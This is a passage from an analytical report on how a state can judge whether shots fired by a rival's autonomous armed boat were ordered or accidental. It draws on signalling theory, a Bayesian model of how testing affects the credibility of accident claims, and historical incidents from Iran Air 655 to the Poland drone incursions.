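If A only makes a statement, it loses little in either column, so B has no reason to accept it. B can believe a government that withdraws its boats, because the loss from withdrawing depends on why they fired. A navy with faulty boats would probably want to bring them in for repair anyway, so it loses little. If A fired to drive B out of the strait, withdrawing would defeat the purpose, and A would rather lose 10 from retaliation than 12 from withdrawing.

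This works only while a guilty A would lose more than 10 by withdrawing its boats. If A had crewed warships ready to replace them, a guilty A might lose only 4, so it would withdraw them too. An innocent A could also have good reasons to keep its boats there. Most of Fearon's examples of costly signals, such as building weapons and mobilising troops, show that a state is willing to fight. A has to show the opposite, which may mean leaving the strait open to a rival that also claims it.

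*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can pay the cost up front, called sinking costs, or create a political penalty for going back on their word, called tying hands. A's prime minister might sink costs by scrapping the boats, or tie hands by promising parliament to resign if anybody finds an order to fire. The promise is worth little if nobody can find such an order. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) tested these two kinds of cost and two others in experiments and found that each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, so a small compensation payment from a rich navy would probably not persuade B.

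Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat can reveal a state's intentions even if making it requires no immediate sacrifice. The threat risks damaging the whole relationship, so a state that doesn't mean it has a reason to keep quiet. If A privately threatened last month to fire on coastguard ships, B should take that seriously now. But an excuse is meant to repair the relationship, so A has good reason to offer one even if it is guilty.

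### Why victims tend to see a plan

B's officials start with a bias towards seeing hostile intent. Jervis proposed that governments tend to see other states as more hostile, and their actions as more centralised and coordinated, than they are. When another state's action hurts them, they tend to believe that the state intended the harm.

An adversary can make either mistake partly because it sees only the result. A foreign minister knows how often ministries at home ignore each other, but doesn't see the muddled meetings in the rival's capital. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy.

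A might make things worse by assuming that its innocence is obvious. Jervis thought that governments which aren't hiding their intentions usually expect others to read them correctly. Knowing that nobody gave an order, A's ministry might issue a two-sentence statement of regret and do nothing more, which would look like contempt to B's government.

Jervis called these ideas hypotheses and supported them mainly with examples from diplomatic history, which don't show how common the errors are. The examples also come from a time when people fired nearly all weapons. An autonomous weapon could strengthen the bias if officials think software does only what somebody told it to. It could also weaken the bias, because people know that computers crash. Experiments on reactions to machine accidents give some evidence about which effect to expect. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and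 Autonomy* takes the gloomier view that decision-makers underestimate how often accidents and randomness matter.

### The two errors and what they cost

If B treats a malfunction as an attack, it may sink the boat or bomb the station that controls it. A's leaders know they ordered no attack, so they see B's response as unprovoked aggression. They may then retaliate for their own dead, and a software fault will have led to a conflict in which both governments believe they are defending themselves.

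If B treats a deliberate attack as a malfunction, A learns that it can shoot at coastguards and only have to apologise. A may then attack again, perhaps somewhere more important. B's allies and sailors may also start to doubt that B will protect them.

A warning can be misread in the same way. Suppose A ordered the boat to fire across a ship's bow to show what it will not tolerate. B's navy blames the shots on a faulty sensor and sends the next ship along the same route. A thinks that B understood the warning and defied it, so it orders the boat to fire at the second ship's hull.

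Which error B should fear more depends on the costs as well as the probabilities, as Jervis noted. Let p be the probability that A ordered the shots. If ignoring an attack would cost B 20 and retaliating for a malfunction would cost it 5, retaliation has the lower expected cost of error when:

20p > 5(1 − p)

This gives p > 0.2, so B could think a malfunction almost four times as likely as an attack and still have reason to retaliate. If retaliating by mistake could start a war in which B would lose 80, the threshold rises to 0.8. Officials may therefore agree about what probably happened and still disagree about whether to retaliate.

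Instead of doing nothing or shooting back, B could also send escorts with its coastguard ships and demand that A lock the guns on its boats while both sides investigate. These steps limit the harm from either error, but escorts bring more armed ships into the strait, which A may see as preparation for an attack.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

Out-of-conditions use is easier for B to judge in one respect, because B can blame A for sending the boat into waters where A had never tested it, even if B doesn't know why the boat fired. The remedy is also clearer. The ferries and fishing boats that confused the model will still be there, whereas a random fault may never recur, so B can demand that A keep its boats out until it has tested them in such traffic. If A refuses, it is knowingly running the risk, even if it was unaware of it before.

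All this depends on B finding out what A tested. B should also be careful about assuming malice, because a reckless navy can be very dangerous without planning to attack, and punishing it as an attacker may lead it to attack.

Theories of escalation help to separate the deployment of a weapon from the shot it fires. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, calls escalation inadvertent when a state crosses a line that it considers harmless but its rival considers important. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, reserves "accidental" for escalation that results from events nobody intended. If A considered an armed robot patrol routine but B considered it an attempt to take over the strait, sending the patrol would be inadvertent escalation. If a robot then fired by mistake, that would also be accidental escalation.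 Johnson warns that such categories overlap. For example, a hacker's false signal could provoke a state into deliberately attacking the wrong country.

Johnson builds on the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to three main causes. The first is the security dilemma, in which a state's attempt to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe. A's boats may be there only to guard fishing grounds, but B sees that they are armed. The second is the confusion of war, which is worse if neither side can explain what its machines are doing. The third is offensive military doctrine. If both navies plan to win by striking first, each has a reason to act before it finds out whether a shot was a mistake.

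Autonomous weapons could also escalate against each other, like A's boat and B's armed escort. Altmann and Sauer compare this with two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon, which reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. One seller eventually noticed and stepped in. Stock exchanges have automatic halts for such cases, but no authority can halt an escalation between two navies.

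### Why A might want to leave B in doubt

So far A has wanted B to know the truth, or at least to believe one clear story, but A can also benefit from leaving B in doubt. If A wants B's coastguard to stay away, an occasional "malfunction" might keep it away without giving B enough proof to rally its allies. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, observe that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

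B may also prefer not to know whether an attack was deliberate. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia blames the targeting software. Turkey asks its NATO ally, the United States, for military action. The United States can't check Russia's claim, but accepting that the shot may have been accidental could let it avoid a war. Leys adds that leaders might retaliate anyway to protect their credibility. If they accept a doubtful excuse, they avoid a war now but make the same excuse more attractive to other governments later.

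The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) proposed a bolder use for uncertainty in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. The chapter addresses the problem that, in the nuclear age, a threat to start a war that would destroy both sides is hard to believe.

Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) retells Schelling's image of two people roped together on a clifftop. One can frighten the other by dancing close to the edge, not quite in control, without having to threaten to jump. In History News Network's version, each wants the other to give in, and whoever will run the greater risk of slipping wins. A threat to take a 60 percent chance of death for both might be credible even though a threat of certain death is not.

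An unpredictable weapon could serve the same purpose. A might announce that its boats will operate unsupervised near a disputed reef and that it can't promise how they will react to anyone who approaches. If a boat then shoots, the shot is not clearly a malfunction or a decision. Nobody chose to fire, but A deliberately created the risk so that B would fear it. In ordinary out-of-conditions use, A only tolerates the risk for the sake of the patrol, so this case belongs closer to "ordered or designed".

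According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, a leader who hands the nuclear launch decision to a computer makes the threat more believable by giving up the choice to hold back, but risks a war if the computer malfunctions.

Sacks, a Marine Corps reserve officer, applies the idea to a naval blockade by autonomous weapons and distinguishes four situations.

| | The defender has convinced its rival that the weapons will fire as announced | The defender has not convinced its rival |
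|---|---|---|
| The weapons behave predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| The weapons do not behave predictably | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable, since both sides know where the line is. The tripwire bluff is the most likely to lead to a misreading after an accident. If A has spent years telling B that A's boats do exactly what they are programmed to do, B will assume that a stray shot was deliberate.

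Sacks also suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous mode can show determination. This is hard to reconcile with Altmann and Sauer's point about identical weapons. If B can't see which mode the boat is in, A could announce the switch but keep an operator in control, so the announcement is another signal that is easy to fake.

A cannot easily use Schelling's strategy and also escape blame afterwards. It has to advertise the danger beforehand to frighten B, which makes it harder to claim later that the danger came as a surprise. B should therefore check what A's officials were saying before the shooting.

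### Reasons to worry less

Leys thinks that governments may tolerate clashes between machines more easily, because losing a drone leaves no grieving families. He imagines an autonomous American aircraft ramming a Chinese drone that has come too close to a piloted jet. Both governments complain, but neither has lost a pilot, so the public is less likely to demand revenge. Past losses of uncrewed aircraft offer some evidence for this.

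The argument is much stronger for A's losses than for B's. If B sinks the boat, A may well accept the loss. But two of B's sailors are still dead, and their families will be as angry as if a person had fired the gun. Leys also expects governments to send uncrewed patrols to places where they would not risk a crew, which could make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". Whether that is an improvement depends on the size of each effect.

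Shoker and colleagues note that autonomous weapons reported in Ukraine do not appear to have caused more escalation than remotely piloted drones. This counts against the idea that autonomy is alarming in itself. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war and had little reason to wonder whether a strike was deliberate, so we can learn little from their case about how an adversary would interpret a first shot in peacetime.

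A better reason for optimism is that B knows far more than what happened in those few seconds. If A and B signed a fishing agreement last week and A's admiral was visiting B's capital, a planned attack makes little sense. A malfunction would be an unlikely coincidence if A had demanded that B leave the strait by noon and the boat fired at 12:05. Governments can usually combine such facts with intelligence reports and reach a sensible view. An attacker who wants something also normally has to ask for it at some point.

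However, context helps B least in a crisis, when B needs it most. A will have more boats at sea, closer to B's ships and perhaps in waters where it has never tested them, so accidents are more likely. Deliberate attacks are also more likely, and B's officials will be expecting one. A shot fired during a crisis looks like it was ordered, but the crisis can also be the reason a malfunctioning boat was near B's ships.

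Using context also takes time. During the Cold War, officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack had at least a few minutes to check them, and B could take a day to think about three bursts from a patrol boat. Altmann and Sauer worry about armed swarms facing each other at close range, where a glint of sunlight might look like a rocket launch and the software would have to react in a fraction of a second.

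## Does better testing make a claim of accident more believable?

On the whole, better testing makes a claim of accident less believable. If everyone knows that A's boats malfunction often, B can easily believe that shots at a coastguard ship were an accident. Thorough testing leaves B with fewer innocent explanations. This answer comes from a calculation made for this report with invented numbers, though several of the ideas in it come from published work.

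### Counting the explanations

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and here we can apply it by counting. Suppose that in a month of crisis there is a 2 in 1,000 chance that A orders a shot at B's coastguard, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a boat fires because of a malfunction, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a boat fires because A sent it into conditions it had never been tested for. We leave out interference by a third party for now.

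In 10,000 such months, the coastguard would come under fire in about 40. A would have ordered the shot in 20 of them, 10 would be malfunctions and 10 would be out-of-conditions shots. Once a boat has fired, B can ignore the 9,960 quiet months. A gave the order in 20 of the remaining 40, so B should put the probability of intent at 50 percent. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(ordered | shot) = P(ordered shot) / P(any shot) = 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5

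Suppose that better testing cuts malfunctions tenfold, and that A later tests its boats in the strait as well, which cuts out-of-conditions shots tenfold. B knows about both improvements.

| Shots per 1,000 months | Ordered | Malfunction | Out of conditions | Probability of intent after a shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra testing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Fewer malfunctions | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 65 percent |
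| Fewer of both | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 91 percent |

Testing prevents accidents without changing how often A orders a shot, so orders account for a larger share of the remaining shots. Similarly, people ignore a smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast, but once it is fixed, they leave the building when it sounds.

A's statement that it was an accident does not change these percentages if a guilty A would say the same.

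### The embassy in Belgrade

A reputation for precision may have made a claim of accident less believable in May 1999, when an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had got the location wrong. The Independent's *Monitor* (1999) quotes China Daily, which called the attack "too smart to be explained" as a mistake in identifying the target or a technical error. In June, an American envoy took a detailed account of the error to Beijing, but China's foreign ministry called it unconvincing (Holland, *Liberation of Kosovo*, 1999).

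The bombs had worked well, because they hit the coordinates that people had given them. The embassy had moved about four years earlier, and according to The National Interest's *Remember When U.S. B-2 Bombers 'Attacked' China?*, the American databases of places not to bomb still lacked its new location. Good test results for the bombs were no evidence that the target list was right. B could make the same mistake by treating good test results for the boat's recognition model as evidence about the officer who chose where to send it.

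One case can't show that the reputation caused the disbelief. Relations were already poor, and the South China Morning Post suggested at the time that public anger over the bombing might conveniently distract people from the approaching anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown of 4 June 1989.

### How often B would retaliate by mistake

A's sailors care about whether B shoots back. Suppose B retaliates whenever the probability of intent is above some threshold. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models retaliation similarly. A rule that makes a state more likely to answer a real attack usually also makes it more likely to retaliate by mistake.

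The table counts wrongful retaliations, meaning those that follow an accident, per 1,000 months of crisis.

| B retaliates above | Before the extra testing | Fewer malfunctions | Fewer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 60 percent | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 80 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 95 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B's threshold is 40 percent, it retaliates after every shot in all three situations, so each accident that testing prevents means one fewer wrongful retaliation. If the threshold is 60 percent, B never retaliates at first, because a shot is as likely to be an accident as an attack. Once malfunctions become rare, B retaliates after every shot, including the 1.1 accidents that still happen. Further testing reduces wrongful retaliations to 0.2, but not back to zero.

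Testing can still be worthwhile at the 60 percent threshold. With both improvements, there are 1.8 fewer accidental shootings and only 0.2 more wrongful retaliations, so A and B are better off unless a wrongful retaliation is more than nine times as bad as an accidental shooting. B also stops ignoring real attacks. But cutting malfunctions without the other improvement prevents 0.9 accidental shootings and adds 1.1 wrongful retaliations, which is a bad result if retaliation might start a war.

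We don't know what thresholds real governments have. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) finds that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation, which suggests that thresholds are fairly high. But high thresholds are the ones that better testing can push a government across.

A government may also need its allies' agreement to retaliate. Suppose B belongs to a four-member alliance that retaliates only if at least three members vote for it. Each member recognises a real attack 80 percent of the time and mistakes an accident for an attack 20 percent of the time. Under Aambø's formula, the alliance would retaliate after about 82 percent of real attacks but only 2.7 percent of accidents. This assumes that the members judge independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely. Independence is especially doubtful here, because all four would know about A's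 excellent safety record and it could mislead them all.

Some governments may not care much about intent. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts may be less forgiving of errors by AI-directed systems than of human errors, and may retaliate to punish a rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. Such a government would retaliate no matter how likely it thought an accident was. Testing would then steadily reduce retaliation for accidents, as it does at the 40 percent threshold.

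### What B knows about the tests

So far B has known about the tests and believed them. If A tests its boats in secret, B still puts the probability of intent at 50 percent, which is below its 60 percent threshold, so it never retaliates even though accidents have become rare. Secret testing therefore avoids the rise in wrongful retaliation, but B also keeps excusing real attacks.

B may be unsure whether to believe A. If it thinks the chances are even that A has made both improvements or neither, it should expect 1.1 accidents per 1,000 months, halfway between 2 and 0.2. The probability of intent is then 65 percent.

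The worst result comes from false claims of improvement. Suppose A announces both improvements but has made neither, and B believes it. B then puts the probability of intent at 91 percent when it should be 50 percent. If B retaliates whenever that probability is above 60 percent, it wrongly retaliates after both of the accidents that occur per 1,000 months. If A had said nothing, B would not have retaliated after either accident.

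In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) discuss system cards, documents that describe an AI system's intended uses, limits and test results. They think the cards could help outsiders interpret a military system's behaviour after an accident. But they warn that outsiders have difficulty verifying the test results, and that rivals may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

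### What the tests leave out

Tests also have to cover the conditions in which A uses the boat. If A has tested only on the open sea, the tests reduce malfunctions but not the unintended shots caused by untested conditions in the strait, so the correct probability that a shot was intended is 65 percent. B might read about "thousands of successful tests", assume that they included the strait, and put the probability at 91 percent. If B retaliates above 80 percent, this misunderstanding alone would make it retaliate, and it would do so wrongfully in 1.1 cases per 1,000 months.

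Good results could also make A overconfident. Suppose the open-sea tests lead its officers to send boats into crowded waters far more often, and out-of-conditions shots rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 months. There would then be 3.1 accidents instead of the original 2, even though the boats malfunction far less, and the probability of intent would fall to 39 percent. A's claim of accident would become more believable only because A had become more reckless.

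### A bad safety record as cover

We have also assumed that A orders the same number of shots whatever B believes. A calculating government would notice that real accidents help it pass off ordered shots as accidental. Suppose B retaliates only when it puts the chance that a shot was ordered above 60 percent. If there are 2 accidents per 1,000 months, A can order almost 3 shots in that time before B's estimate reaches the threshold, since 3 out of 5 is 60 percent. If there are 0.2 accidents, A can order fewer than 0.3.

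Good testing therefore takes away most of A's cover, and A may respond by ordering fewer shots. In Aambø's model, an aggressive state attacks only if the probability of retaliation is below a certain level:

R < gain / (gain + cost)

Here R is the probability of retaliation, the gain is what the state gets from an unanswered attack, and the cost is the harm it suffers from retaliation. If the gain and the cost are equal, an R of one half or more is enough to deter the attack. If A orders fewer shots, 91 percent is too high, because it was calculated on the assumption that A would keep ordering 2.

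The literature gives this argument some support. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several possible attackers facing a defender who cannot be sure which of them attacked. When one becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, and the others can "hide behind" it and attack more. In our case, A can hide its attacks behind its own accidents. The model also shows that reducing false alarms, in which the defender perceives an attack that never happened, strengthens deterrence. An accident that looks like an attack is quite similar to a false alarm, but the model is about who attacked, so applying it to intent is our own step.

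Now suppose A's boats have a terrible record, with 10 malfunctions and 1 out-of-conditions shot per 1,000 months. If A also orders 2 shots in that time, B should put the probability that any given shot was intended at only 15 percent. Even if B's threshold for retaliating were 40 percent, A could order about 7 shots per 1,000 months without retaliation. A might therefore decide that a proper test programme is not in its interest.

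Baliga and colleagues describe a real attack that benefited from this kind of doubt. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. In that case the unreliable machines belonged to the victim, but the same reasoning applies, because people who expect breakdowns have less reason to suspect an attack.

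B can protect itself by checking which ships the accidents hit. If one in ten vessels in the strait is a coastguard ship and faults strike at random, only 1.1 of the 11 accidents should hit the coastguard. If all of A's ordered shots hit the coastguard, the probability that a shot at a coastguard ship was intended is 2 out of 3.1, or 65 percent, instead of 15 percent. But faults may not strike at random. A model that has learned to treat fast-approaching vessels as attackers would hit the coastguard more often than the ferries, without any order.

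An outsider could also exploit a good record. Baliga and colleagues find that others are more likely to mimic attackers whose attacks are easier to detect and attribute. Similarly, a hacker who wanted B to retaliate against A would prefer to take over one of A's boats with an excellent record, because B would be less likely to blame a fault. If such interference caused 0.5 shots per 1,000 months, the probability of intent after both improvements would be 74 percent instead of 91 percent.

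### Admitting a weakness in advance

Testing can make an accident claim more believable if A publishes the boat's errors. In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues argue that a state's claim of malfunction may be more credible if a vulnerability it had already disclosed caused the incident. This is the closest support in the literature for the idea that better testing makes such claims more believable. The article gives no numbers, but we can extend the example to see how large the effect might be.

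Suppose A has made both improvements and publicly reports that the boat still misidentifies ships when the sun is low. The sun is low only a tenth of the time, but nine tenths of the remaining accidents happen then. A could order a shot at any hour.

| When the boat fires | Ordered shots | Accidents | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.2 | 0.18 | 53 percent |
| Any other time | 1.8 | 0.02 | 99 percent |

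The report lets B excuse most accidents and still recognise most attacks. Without it, B would put the probability of an attack at 91 percent in either case. If B's threshold for retaliating is 60 percent, the report reduces wrongful retaliations from 0.2 to 0.02 per 1,000 months, so a specific admission is more useful to an honest A than a good average score.

If A were dishonest, it could order all its shots in low sun. The true probability that a shot at that time was intended would then be 92 percent, while B might still put it at 53. The report would also show an enemy when to send a disguised ship past the boat. B would therefore have reason to ask what A had done about the fault since disclosing it. A would have a much weaker excuse if it had left the fault in place for three years than if it had locked the guns at sunset.

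### When is published testing a costly signal?

Could A's testing also persuade B, before anything goes wrong, that A does not plan to attack? *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks at how governments can make their intentions about AI believable. It takes the four kinds of costly signal that Quek studied and applies them to AI. Several of its examples involve testing. The last column is our own assessment.

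| Kind of cost | An example from *Decoding Intentions* | What it would tell B about A's intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate AI models | Much, if somebody would notice and punish a broken promise |
| Sunk costs: paid at the start | Large investments in test facilities | Little, because an attacker also wants boats that work |
| Installment costs: paid in the future | Continued verification of AI systems | More, if B or a neutral party sees the results |
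| Reducible costs: paid at the start but partly recoverable | Investment in more interpretable models | Something, if it makes a secret order harder to pass off as a fault |

The second row shows why spending money is not enough. A test range might cost A $500 million, but it would cost the same and be just as useful if A were planning to attack. So although the range is good evidence that A takes reliability seriously, it is almost no evidence that A is peaceful.

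Publishing good results can still signal restraint, because a government that does so gives up the excuse that an attack was an accident. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that B's threshold is 60 percent and A loses 10 units each time B retaliates. Before publication, B never retaliates. After A publishes convincing results for the strait, B retaliates after every shot. If A orders no attacks, it would still have 0.2 accidents per 1,000 months, so it should expect to lose 2 units over that period. If it also kept ordering 2 shots per 1,000 months, it should expect to lose 22. If B's trust is worth more than 2 units to A but less than 22, only a government that does not plan to attack should want to publish.

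This argument is also our own, although it relies on the established idea that a signal is credible when sending it would hurt a dishonest sender more than an honest one. Publishing makes A more trustworthy before an incident by making its claims of accident less believable afterwards, even if A is honest. If A is peaceful, it accepts some risk of wrongful retaliation to show that it won't often need to claim an accident.

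The signal fails if A can still blame untested conditions. If it publishes results only for the open sea, it can fire in the strait and say the boats were never tested there. To give up that excuse, A would also have to promise to keep the boats out of untested waters, and B would have to be able to see where they go. A promise of "rigorous testing" that names no conditions, publishes no results and lets nobody check is no evidence of good intent, because a government planning an attack could make it just as easily as one that wasn't. The promises about testing in the 2023 Political Declaration are nearly as weak, although a state that endorsed them might be somewhat embarrassed if caught breaking them.

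Even a good signal may not last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it might do with much more powerful AI. It warns that an aggressive state can feign restraint if it gives up little compared with what it hopes to gain later, and that a state's intentions may change after it has sent the signal. Both warnings apply to the strait. A might accept years of testing without an embarrassing incident so that it could launch one surprise attack on a disputed islet. Or an honest government might publish its results and then lose an election, leaving its successor with well-tested boats and an unearned reputation for restraint.

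## What happened in past incidents where intent was unclear?

Real governments have had to judge incidents like the one in the strait without knowing any of the probabilities. In most of the cases below, people or conventional software caused the harm, and none matches A's boat exactly. But they show how little an injured state may know at first, and how long it may wait for an explanation it can check.

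### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, missiles from the American cruiser Vincennes destroyed it over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The Iranians knew that the Airbus was on a scheduled flight, inside a recognised air corridor, climbing normally and transmitting a civilian identification code. They also knew that Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft automatically and guides missiles to them, but they had no way of knowing what the ship's crew believed.

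The Pentagon first announced that the ship had shot down an Iranian F-14 fighter. Later that day, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that the aircraft was an airliner, but said it had been outside the corridor, descending, and heading for the ship at high speed. President Reagan called the shooting a "proper defensive action". Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, went to the UN Security Council and accused the United States of a deliberate attack.

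Nearly everything Crowe had said about the flight turned out to be wrong. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the flight from data that Aegis had recorded. The public version of its report, released in August, showed that the system had tracked the Airbus correctly, in the corridor and climbing, while sailors in the control room reported that it was descending and speeding up. One of them had also reported a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes to decide. Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's perception. The crew had radioed warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

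Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired, but this did not come out until 1992, four years later, when Crowe confirmed it on American television.

Iran did not retaliate openly. About two weeks after the shooting, it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Many historians think the loss of the airliner helped to persuade Iran's leaders that the United States would do whatever it took to stop them from winning, although Iran was also exhausted and losing ground. If so, Iran backed down partly because it mistook an error for deliberate policy. Iranian officials still call the shooting deliberate, and cite the medal that Rogers received in 1990 for his time in command. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay compensation, without accepting legal liability, but this did not change their minds.

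Aegis did not learn from examples, and its data were correct. The crew misread the data, partly because the large displays did not show altitude and sailors had to get it from small separate readouts. A modern decision aid could make such mistakes more likely if its display is confusing, or the aid itself could misidentify the aircraft. In the second case, tapes like Fogarty's would be less useful because learned models are partly opaque.

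### An American drone, 2019

A deliberate shot can also look like a mistake. On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. The Americans knew where and when they had lost it, but not who in Iran had given the order.

Iran immediately said it had shot down the drone. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards called it a clear message to the United States, and another senior officer said his men had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had been in Iranian airspace, and each published maps. Despite Iran's statements, President Trump told reporters that he found it hard to believe the shootdown was intentional, and suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" might have been responsible. He added that it would have made a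 big difference if a person had been on board.

That night Trump called off air strikes already being prepared, saying they might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He may really have doubted that Iran's leaders gave the order, or he may have wanted to leave both countries a way out. Either way, the case supports Leys's view that governments tolerate the loss of machines more easily. It tells us less about autonomous weapons, because the drone was the target and people fired the missile.

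### India's missile, 2022

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. On the evening of 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object inside India on radar and tracked it for about seven minutes. The object turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border at supersonic speed and fell near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged some property but hurt nobody. It carried no warhead.

India said nothing for two days. Pakistan's military described the flight in public on 10 March and asked for an explanation. On 11 March India's defence ministry announced that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had led to the accidental firing of a missile, and expressed regret. Pakistan then asked why India had not warned it immediately, why the missile had turned, whether it had a self-destruct mechanism, and whether India's armed forces or some "rogue elements" had been handling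 it. Pakistan also demanded a joint investigation, which India did not grant.

India later changed its explanation. In August 2022 the Indian air force said the government had dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures. According to court papers reported in 2024, the crew had also left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in during the inspection. The original word "malfunction" was therefore misleading, because the missile seems to have worked and people had mishandled it. Pakistan's suspicions about the inquiry were understandable, but no evidence has emerged that India meant to fire.

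Pakistan's response stayed diplomatic. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. If this is true, Pakistan judged the situation correctly before India had offered any explanation. The circumstances helped, because a single unarmed missile with no particular target did not look like an attack, and a ceasefire along the disputed border in Kashmir had been holding for a year. A US State Department spokesperson also said there was no indication of anything other than an accident.

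The same flight would have looked very different in May 2025, when India fired missiles of this type at Pakistani air bases during a four-day conflict. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead.

Loose procedures caused the 2022 launch, which involved no learned software. Such a launch is easier to explain than one caused by a model's weights. India could name and dismiss three people, but A might have nobody obvious to dismiss if its boat had fired because of a pattern in the training data.

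### Drones over Poland, 2025

During a large Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, drones crossed into Poland for about seven hours. Prime Minister Donald Tusk reported 19 violations of Polish airspace. Many of the drones came directly from Belarus, and one was later found more than 200 kilometres inside Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four of them, and nobody was hurt.

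Tusk and his foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the drones' entry into Poland was no mistake. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland and offered to discuss the matter. Belarus, Russia's ally, said electronic jamming had thrown the drones off course and that it had warned Poland they were coming. Poland's top general confirmed the warning. Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake, and Tusk publicly contradicted him. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the act reckless whether or not it was intentional, so he could condemn Russia for sending drones so close to the border without having to know why they crossed it.

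The number of drones looks like strong evidence of intent only if any accidents would have been independent of one another. Russia launched more than 400 drones that night. If, for illustration, each had a 1 in 100 chance of straying into Poland, about four would be expected to do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in a million. But one powerful jammer, or one wrong set of coordinates loaded into a whole batch, could mislead many drones at once. The distance some of them travelled and the hours over which they arrived make a single jamming incident less likely, but don't rule out a shared navigation fault.

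The wreckage did not settle the question either. Much of it came from Gerberas, cheap foam and plywood drones that Russia often uses as decoys. Decoys would be an odd choice for an attack, though they make sense as a way to test how NATO responds. The Belarusian warning is just as ambiguous, because an ally would send one whether it was innocent or preparing an excuse.

Some of the early evidence Poland had as it tried to work out whether Russia's drones had malfunctioned was wrong. A Polish diplomat showed the Security Council a photograph of a damaged house in the village of Wyryki. Days later the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house after its guidance failed, and a government minister said this was the likely explanation.

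Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies and temporarily closed its border with Belarus. The alliance moved more aircraft to its eastern flank. No ally attacked Russia. The dispute about intent does not appear to have been publicly resolved.

Poland had faced a simpler case in November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the village of Przewodów during a Russian barrage against Ukraine. Early reports said the missile was Russian. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders were saying, based on its trajectory, that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Radar tracks can show where a weapon came from, but they are much less useful for showing why 19 drones turned west.

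Gerberas mostly follow routes that people have set in advance, so this is again only a partial comparison with AI. Their owner can also blame the other side's jamming more plausibly than the owner of a drone that navigates by onboard vision could. As vision-guided drones spread, owners will be able to blame the vision software instead.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. CNN's *Iranian president will talk about a deadly school strike* (2026) gives Iranian officials' count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Other Iranian figures are higher, and nobody has published a final count.

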